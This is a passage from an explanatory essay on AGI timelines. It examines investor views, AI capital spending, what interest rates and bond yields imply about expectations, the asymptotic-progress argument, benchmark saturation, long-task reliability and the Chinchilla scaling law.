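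GPT-6 Astra's results are mixed evidence for this view. It scored 41.4% on multi-step office workflows, as one would expect if exceptions are the hard part. But it also scored up to 99.9% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which is harder to explain for someone who sees "0 indication" that language models will be good at new things. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle the matter, because Casado expects machines to excel wherever fixed axioms narrow the search.

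Of the investors discussed here, Casado comes closest to the asymptotic argument. "I feel like everything is a sigmoid," he told Labenz, meaning an S-shaped curve. But he didn't say at what level progress would flatten or when AGI would arrive. Labenz agreed that progress would probably level off, but said it was hard to imagine this happening below the human level. Casado also described competition among AI companies by comparing them to the runners in Zeno's paradox, who get ever closer without arriving. In this comparison, the leading company must spend perhaps ten times as much for each further improvement, so its rivals keep closing the gap without quite catching up.

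In a conversation carried in StationLM's *Feed Drop from The Generalist* (2025), Casado said coding was the area where AI had surprised him and that he "would never have guessed it'd be this good". Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of human extinction from AI, revisited the 2024 interview in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. Shapira argues that ten years ago anyone could list things AI clearly couldn't do, such as hold a conversation or draw a picture on request, and that such a list is now hard to write. That is evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the remaining gaps are small.

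Casado has a large stake in AI despite these doubts. He told Labenz that a16z probably had the largest portfolio of AI companies, and his own investments include the coding company Cursor and World Labs, which builds 3D models of scenes. He also opposes new regulation of AI, which is easier to defend if AGI is far off. In late 2025 he compared the AI boom to the internet boom in early 1996, which still had years to run.

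### Other doubters

The newsletter VC Unfiltered, from the startup investor 1752vc, puts AGI "four unsolved problems away": today's models have no real memory, are optimised for the score instead of the goal behind it, lack a sound grasp of cause and effect, and can't learn while in use. It recommends combining existing models into larger systems, since the models themselves are becoming interchangeable. That advice favours the small companies 1752vc funds, which build on other people's models. Another venture investor, David Evans of Sentiero Ventures, told 1Mby1M (2025) that, according to most of the research he had read, developers must "start fresh and clean" to reach AGI.

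Both think current methods have a ceiling, as did most respondents in the AAAI survey. Neither they nor Casado argues that neuroscience and behavioural science must merge before AGI is possible.

### What the spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the world's AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital spending from company filings and forecasts. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the 2027 column is the paper's own estimate.

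| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the AI developer Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is nearly 14 years of revenue at the company's September rate of $65 billion a year.

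These sums overlap. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to use its chips. Amazon is building partly because Anthropic has promised to pay, so counting both Amazon's spending and Anthropic's promise as evidence of confidence in AI would count much of the same bet twice.

Wachter and Wachter also calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold for the investment expected by 2027 to break even. If nothing else changed, this would add about five percentage points to US economic growth in total by 2030. That would be a large effect for one technology, but far smaller than the effect of machines that can do every job. Their more dramatic scenarios, which add as much as 58 points, assume further leaps in productivity, each with a 50% chance of happening in a given year. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty,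 not to estimate what the companies believe.

Even a company that thinks AGI unlikely can have good reason to spend heavily. Suppose it invests $100 billion and expects to recover $80 billion from ordinary AI products. Suppose also that it sees a 5% chance of reaching AGI, which would bring in $1 trillion. The expected return is

0.95 × $80 billion + 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $126 billion

A $20 billion investment in AGI can be worthwhile on average even if the company would lose the money 19 times out of 20, provided the payoff in the remaining case is large enough. A company certain of AGI would make the same investment, so an outsider can't work out from the spending alone how likely the company thinks AGI is.

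Heavy spending may also pay off without AGI. In *Bitter Economics*, Casado (2025) argues that money used to be of limited help in software, because adding people to a project often slowed it down. AI developers can turn money directly into better products by buying more data and chips. Casado expects this to change the economy in much the same way whether or not AGI emerges, at least until the industry hits "the next wall of complexity".

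An investor who believes in AGI can still pay too much for it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a guest on the a16z podcast episode *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (2024), predicted that AGI won't need a trillion dollars. If he is right, a company that spends a trillion dollars to reach AGI has made a very bad investment, because a competitor can reach it for much less.

Long-term investments also don't clearly show when investors expect AGI. The academic Ethan Mollick has asked how investors who expect AGI soon can justify backing startups that take five to ten years to pay off. Founder Collective's *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?* answers that people adopt technology slowly. Smartphones, for example, took a decade to reach 70% of Americans. A venture investor can therefore expect AGI within a few years and still back a company that will take ten years to pay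 off.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. In October, Hassabis had shortened his AGI timeline to two to three years.

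These claims are compatible because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect one company to make, discounted for time and risk. AGI could arrive on schedule but earn its developers little profit because competition drives down its price. This is a real possibility if followers catch up as quickly as Casado thinks. Higher interest rates or new regulation could also reduce the value of AI companies without delaying AGI.

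Shares can even fall because investors expect AI to succeed. In February 2026, Citrini published a widely read essay describing a scenario in which companies replace white-collar staff with AI so quickly that consumer demand collapses by 2028. The stock market dropped soon afterwards, and some people blamed the essay, as the host recalls in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It is uncertain whether the essay caused the drop.

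A long slump in share prices could still delay AGI by making it harder to pay for computing power. The slump would then be a cause of the delay rather than a sign that investors expected it.

### The interest-rate test

Economists have looked for a price that would move in the same direction whether AI turned out well or badly. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. In the two extreme outcomes they consider, AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, or causes human extinction.

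People who expect to be much richer in the future have little reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer savings to lend, so borrowers must pay more for them. The simplest version of the theory is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + (1/σ) × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ is time preference, or how much people prefer having something now to later, and it rises with the risk of extinction. The factor 1/σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, such as being poor now and rich later.

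Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and 1/σ at 1 for a rough calculation. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At 30% growth, people would be about 14 times richer after ten years. An extra dollar would then be worth only a fourteenth as much to them as it is today, so they would lend a dollar now only in return for a very large repayment. Economists' estimates of 1/σ run from about 0.5 to 5, but even at 0.5, growth of 30% implies a rate of 16%.

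Actual rates are far below this. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. Halperin concluded that financial markets don't predict 30% growth in the next 20 or 30 years "with any strong degree of confidence". He added that the method couldn't reliably detect a rise in growth to 5%, which would be astonishing for the United States.

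### How much the test can rule out

The test is much weaker against a modest probability of AGI than the jump from 3% to 31% suggests. Suppose that growth stays at 2% for 20 years and AI may then raise it to 30%. The table shows the 30-year real rate for different probabilities of that rise in growth, using the same values of ρ and 1/σ.

| Probability that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
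|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate rises so slowly because investors value a bond mainly for the scenarios in which they will need the money. If AI makes everyone rich, a bond's payout will be worth very little to its owner. A 10% chance of that outcome lowers the bond's price by only about 10%, which adds a third of a percentage point to the annual interest rate over 30 years.

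A rate of 2.75% is thus strong evidence that investors are not generally convinced explosive growth is coming, but only weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance. If high-level machine intelligence would quickly bring growth of 30%, the rate conflicts with the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042. Investors may expect AGI later than researchers do, or they may expect it just as soon but think that factories, laws and habits will take decades to catch up. The test concerns when the economy will be transformed, and AGI could come well before then.

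Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first presented the argument in 2023, they concluded that low interest rates meant either that timelines were long or that markets were badly underestimating AI. Financial markets are usually good at combining information, but the forecasters in Todd's comparison also had good reason to be accurate and still underestimated AI.

### Objections to the formula

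The Ramsey rule leaves out the effect of uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, this subtracts Var/(2σ²) from the interest rate, where Var is the variance of growth. With 1/σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 4% would leave the interest rate unchanged if the standard deviation of growth also rose from zero to 20 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result in a fuller model. In their model, expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, but the risks are so large that the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point.

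The formula also assumes that each extra dollar becomes less valuable as people consume more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that if AI keeps inventing products people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could remain as valuable to people as they get richer. Faster growth would then not raise interest rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

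Inequality may be a more serious problem. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds for protection. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it will control, so competition for wealth beforehand pushes interest rates as high as 16%, a figure that Blockworks contrasts with the later result. Theory alone doesn't establish whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates.

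Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates are higher where and when people expect faster growth. This supports the formula for ordinary changes in growth. But people in these countries weren't expecting 30% growth or the automation of most work, so the data can't show whether the relationship would hold in either case.

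### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors react to news about AI. A July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The study measures changes in the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. A yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.

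Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline often began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Under the Ramsey rule, yields would have risen if good news about AI had raised expected growth.

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to sort the releases into good and bad news. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, and was smaller and statistically insignificant around the second.

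Many other events move bond prices, so the economists compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time for the 15-day windows and 13% of the time for the 30-day windows. The second figure is too high to rule out luck. Another test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. More than half the releases came in 2025, and their windows overlap heavily. The evidence that yields fall is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

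An earlier version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell, so the pattern held after many new releases were added. PIMCO found a similar decline across 43 release days in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*. The company manages bond funds, which gain when yields fall, and concludes that AI may be good for bonds in the medium term.

It's harder to say why yields fall. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Both would be strange reactions to news that AI is progressing faster. The sizes are also hard to accept, because thirty declines of about 0.098 points add up to nearly three percentage points, yet real rates were at their highest in over 20 years soon after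 the study period ended. Either other forces more than offset the effect of AI, or the estimate is too large.

Andrews and Farboodi list several explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth. In Maresca's, people who fear losing out buy safe bonds. In another, AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of their gains. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth would improve public finances. The data can't show which of these explanations is correct.

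Each of these explanations weakens the interest-rate test, because if news that brings AGI closer *lowers* yields, low yields are no longer evidence that investors think AGI is far away. A follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights the developer kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Investors seem to care about who will control and profit from AI, which the Ramsey rule doesn't account for, as well as how fast it improves.

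## The argument that progress toward AGI is asymptotic

The asymptotic argument has four premises:

1. Each extra unit of effort, whether money, computing power or research time, improves AI by less than the one before.
2. The gains will go on shrinking, so AI will approach a ceiling.
3. The ceiling lies at or below general intelligence.
4. Nothing will raise the ceiling in time to matter.

Shrinking gains alone don't imply a ceiling. Suppose AI improves by 1 point in its first year, 1/2 in its second, 1/4 in its third, and so on. The total never reaches 2. Yearly gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but their total passes 2 in year 4, 5 in year 83 and 10 in year 12,367, and it eventually passes any number. After three years the totals are 1.75 and 1.83, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data couldn't tell which series AI was following. The second series also shows that progress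 can become extremely slow without having a ceiling.

The argument also has to show that diminishing returns to effort would slow progress over time. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective computation produces the same improvement. Returns per unit of computation then fall steeply, but if effective computation grows tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI would still improve by the same amount every year, which they would call slow. If capabilities instead grew in proportion to computation, progress would be exponential. They consider anything between the two possible.

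Whether the ceiling is below AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A ceiling that stops AI from creating a new theory of physics would rule out AGI as Hassabis defines it, but might be well above Legg's minimal AGI.

The last premise is a prediction about whether researchers will invent new methods. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI had gone through two or three "seismic shifts" in his 15 years in the field, including the switch to neural networks and the arrival of language models. He expected more. But he considers the years researchers spent training agents on video games a misstep, so a new direction doesn't always raise the limit on what AI can do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may look harder for new methods if scaling stalls,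 which makes a permanent stall less likely but doesn't establish when a stall would end.

### Three claims that share the name

People who call AI progress asymptotic may mean that current methods have a limit, that progress will be slow as AI nears human level, or that intelligence itself has a limit. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) claims that AGI cannot emerge from today's kinds of neural network at any scale. It relies partly on two old philosophical arguments. The first is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. Searle concluded that following rules is not the same as understanding, but the usual definitions of AGI require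 only performance. The second argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This would set machines below people only if human mathematicians escaped the same limit, which nobody has established.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini takes seriously the possibility that progress will stall, but does not commit to it. He describes a future in which language models reach their limit within a year or two, either because data, computing power or funding runs out, or because the underlying design has a hard limit, as an earlier technique called the support vector machine did. He also considers the opposite possibility, that the technology is only getting started. Only a hard limit in the design would limit the method itself. Developers can relieve a shortage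 of data or money, and models would then resume improving.

Karpathy's argument concerns the work that remains after a system performs well in a demonstration. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has what he calls its first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second nine and 99.9% a third, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He learned this from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986, and Karpathy had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and in 2025 he still thought self-driving was far from finished.

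Patel objected that much of that time went into basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from general-purpose models, so moving AI into a new job might be more like moving a working car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still have many gaps. He conceded that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, but he thought much professional programming needs to be as reliable as driving, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

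Karpathy's estimate of about a decade is an intuition from experience rather than a calculation. He calls the remaining problems "tractable", so he expects slow progress without a ceiling below human level. Some of the gaps he listed have since narrowed. For example, he said agents couldn't use computers, but GPT-6 Astra now scores 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0.

### Arle's thesis and the limits of intelligence

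In *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025), the neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle argues from physics, computational complexity and benchmarks that an AGI's cognition would have a ceiling. Each of the three supports some kind of limit. But a limit would delay AGI only if it were near or below human level, which is much harder to show.

Physics limits computation. Nothing can send information faster than light, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy. Genewein and colleagues add that many experiments can't be sped up, because they depend on slow processes in organisms, economies and the weather that nobody can simulate precisely enough. The reply to Casado's argument about simulation also applies here. A human brain operates within all these limits on about 20 watts, so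 they can't rule out human-level intelligence. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, which leaves room for machines to be far less efficient than brains.

The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on unknown physics that no algorithm can reproduce. If general intelligence also depended on such physics, digital machines could stall below human level even though brains reach it. Genewein and colleagues instead assume that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, which they describe as a widely accepted but disputed view.

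Biology offers a more direct argument for a limit near human level. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the laws of physics may prevent the human brain from evolving to be much more powerful. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes seem to have reached similar levels of intelligence despite being only distantly related. It questions whether humans are much more intelligent than these animals, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes much of human success to knowledge that people accumulate and pass on.

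The resemblance between species suggests that intelligence may have a general limit, but these animals could also share a limit because they all have to grow their brains, feed them and carry them around. Machines don't have the same constraints. Developers can give an AI more memory, run it faster, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of many copies. If Henrich is right that shared knowledge explains human success, the ability to share it quickly should matter a great deal.

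Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs as it gets larger. If solving a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. On such problems, even large increases in computing power produce small gains. But these limits on efficiency usually concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well in practice. Some are also unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI models have produced candidate refutations of one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems must take exponentially long in the worst case.

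The AI researcher François Chollet used a different mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, to argue in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when performance is averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that this average includes worlds that, unlike the real one, have a future with no describable relation to the past, and that people would do badly in those worlds too.

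If simpler worlds count for more, a best possible agent does exist. This agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term results. No computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues explain that algorithms can approximate it from below and improve with more computation. The brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence. Arle's general idea is therefore correct by this measure, since intelligence has an upper limit and some ways of approaching it have steeply diminishing returns. But nothing in the theory implies that the practical limit for machines is near human level.

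Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. A single system might level off sooner. The researchers work for a company that is trying to build AGI, but they base their argument on properties of computers that anyone can check, such as faster processing and exact copying.

Chess is the usual benchmark example. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, points out that chess engines quickly surpassed people and then slowed down at an Elo rating somewhat above 3,500, while the best humans seem limited to about 3,000. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available points. Howey expects AI in general to reach a limit "at some multiple beyond us". If he is right, AGI will arrive before AI reaches that limit, so the limit won't delay it.

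### How the height of the ceiling changes the date

Whether ability reaches a given level depends on the height of the ceiling. Suppose ability starts at zero and half of the remaining gap to the ceiling closes each year. With a ceiling of 100, ability is 50 after one year, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. It passes 95 after about 4.3 years but never reaches 100. With a ceiling of 110, it passes 100 after about 3.5 years.

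| Ceiling | Years to reach 95 | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | never | never |
| 100 | 4.3 | never |
| 101 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 110 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The yearly gains are 50, 25 and 12.5 points with a ceiling of 100, and 55, 27.5 and 13.75 with a ceiling of 110. Each gain is half the previous one in both cases, so a forecaster who sees only that the gains are halving cannot tell whether the ceiling is above or below human level.

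In the table, ability reaches 100 either soon or never, and no case takes decades. It would take 30 years on this curve only if the ceiling were about a ten-millionth of a point above 100, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. A forecast of decades makes more sense if the gap to the ceiling closes slowly. For instance, if half the gap closes every ten years and the ceiling is 110, ability reaches 100 in about 35 years. The date then depends mostly on the speed of progress, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine.

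Human performance is also usually imperfect. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, which in Karpathy's terms is between five and six nines of reliability per mile. If each nine takes the same amount of work, a self-driving car can match a human driver after a finite amount of work, even though it can never become perfect.

### Why test scores flatten

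Scores on a test marked out of 100% must flatten as models approach the maximum, even if the models' ability keeps improving. The chess ratings may have flattened for a similar reason. Elo depends only on game results, so when top engines draw most of their games against each other, a better engine can gain only a small rating lead.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to get. If the best models are indistinguishable but well below that score, they call the benchmark stagnated. Saturation may mean that AI has mastered the task. A benchmark may stagnate because the models share a weakness or because the test has flaws, and a new method can end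 the stagnation.

Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were saturated, and the share rose with age. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate. Scores on an old benchmark therefore normally level off, which is not evidence that AI in general has stopped improving.

The count itself is rather fragile. For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is then

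S = e^(−R²)

which is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they separate. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Take an invented test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives an index of 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 400 gives 0.24, which they class as low.

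In their real data, this change left fewer than one in five benchmarks in the same class, although their order remained similar. The index also uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation by itself. The study is stronger evidence that older benchmarks tend to lose their usefulness than it is for the exact count of 29.

### Small gains in reliability and long tasks

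Flattening scores can even accompany explosive growth in what a model can do. Suppose a task consists of a chain of steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The length of chain it completes half the time is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
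|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 | 223 |

Each improvement makes the chain about ten times longer, even though the second is a tenth the size of the first in percentage points and would look like a stall on a chart of test scores.

If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, then each one multiplies the length of the chain by ten, so the length grows exponentially with work. His estimate that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years would mean the length doubled about every six to nine months. METR's seven-month doubling time for AI agents falls within that range. The match may be a coincidence, since driving and office work differ in many ways, but a "march of nines" that seems slow to the engineers doing it is compatible with very fast growth in task length.

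*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the formula and tests whether language models behave this way. It notes that the multiplication of errors usually appears as an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, for example, used similar assumptions in a 2023 presentation with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." The same formula shows that once reliability is high, small improvements make the chain much longer. For the chain to double in length every period, starting from one step, reliability only has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so the length grows exponentially even as the gains in reliability shrink.

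The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model had the facts and the plan, any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

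In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although a single-step test would have shown almost no difference between them. The benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, but Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a formula to it because they had at most four sizes per family.

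Reliability also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. The growing length of the text the model had to read might have caused this, or the model's own mistakes might have made further mistakes more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy at that turn dropped as the share of errors rose, and making the models larger didn't help. A plausible reason is that training to predict text teaches a model to continue the pattern before it, including a pattern of wrong answers.

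This looks like the kind of ceiling that the asymptotic argument needs, since more scale didn't remove it, but it was a limit of one method and developers overcame it by adopting another. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. The models' reasoning also made no use of the earlier answers.

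Finally, they measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even open models with hundreds of billions of weights could do no more than six. The table shows the results for some of the leading reasoning models of 2025, and the per-step reliability each result would imply if all steps were equally reliable.

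| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The values in the last column differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models would have scored the same on a benchmark of single additions, and there would have seemed to be no room left for improvement.

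Adding up numbers is much simpler than doing a job, and a simple program can add them perfectly. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world, where there may be several good plans and many possible actions. Real work is easier in some respects, because people and AI agents can often notice a mistake and undo it. The experiment shows that large gains can be hard to see in test scores, but it doesn't show that this is generally the case.

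Task length isn't automatically the right scale either. Changing the scale can't change the date on which AI reaches human level, because the threshold moves along with the curve. If a job requires chains of 693 steps, a model qualifies at 99.9% reliability per step whether the chart shows reliability or task length. But changing the scale does change the forecast someone gets by extending the line, so a person who wants an early or late date can often find a scale that gives it.

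A real ceiling would show up on both scales. If a model's reliability could never exceed 99.5% per step, the longest chain it could complete half the time would level off at about 138 steps. A flattening curve is therefore much better evidence for the asymptotic argument when the measure has no built-in maximum.

AGI may also require abilities that more nines of reliability wouldn't provide. Karpathy includes continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills after training, in his list of what models lack. He complained that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". A model without that ability can't learn a new job the way a person does, however reliably it performs each step.

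## Diminishing returns from computing power and data

The first premise of the asymptotic argument is that each extra unit of effort improves AI by less than the one before. This clearly holds for one measure, the error that language models make when they predict text. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate this error to a model's size, data and training computation, and they include an asymptote. Developers are also running into limits on text, chips, power and money. But smaller gains in prediction don't necessarily mean smaller gains in ability, and developers can improve models in ways that the formulas leave out.

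### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Researchers call the resulting formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained to test its findings:

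L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra error from a model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

E is the irreducible loss. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero, so the loss approaches E without reaching it. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the "entropy of natural text", the part nobody could predict because a writer could reasonably have continued in several ways. After "she ordered a", for example, even a perfect predictor can't be sure what comes next.

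The 2022 fit gave a = 0.34, so multiplying the number of weights by ten divides the size error by about 2.2 (10^0.34 ≈ 2.2). Halving the size error takes about 7.7 times as many weights, and halving it twice takes about 59 times as many.

Some of the constants from 2022 were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. The original team confirmed this mistake. The team had also reported error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

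| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Both columns describe models from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since changed their model designs and training data, so the constants are mainly of historical interest. They still show how this kind of curve behaves. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so ten times the weights and ten times the text together require 100 times the computation. The next table applies the re-estimated formula to Chinchilla and three much larger training runs.

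| Training computation relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Distance above E | Improvement on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | – |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.831 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation closes about 56% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. If developers multiply computation by the same factor every year, the loss levels off toward E. The first two premises of the asymptotic argument are therefore correct for loss.

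### What the asymptote measures

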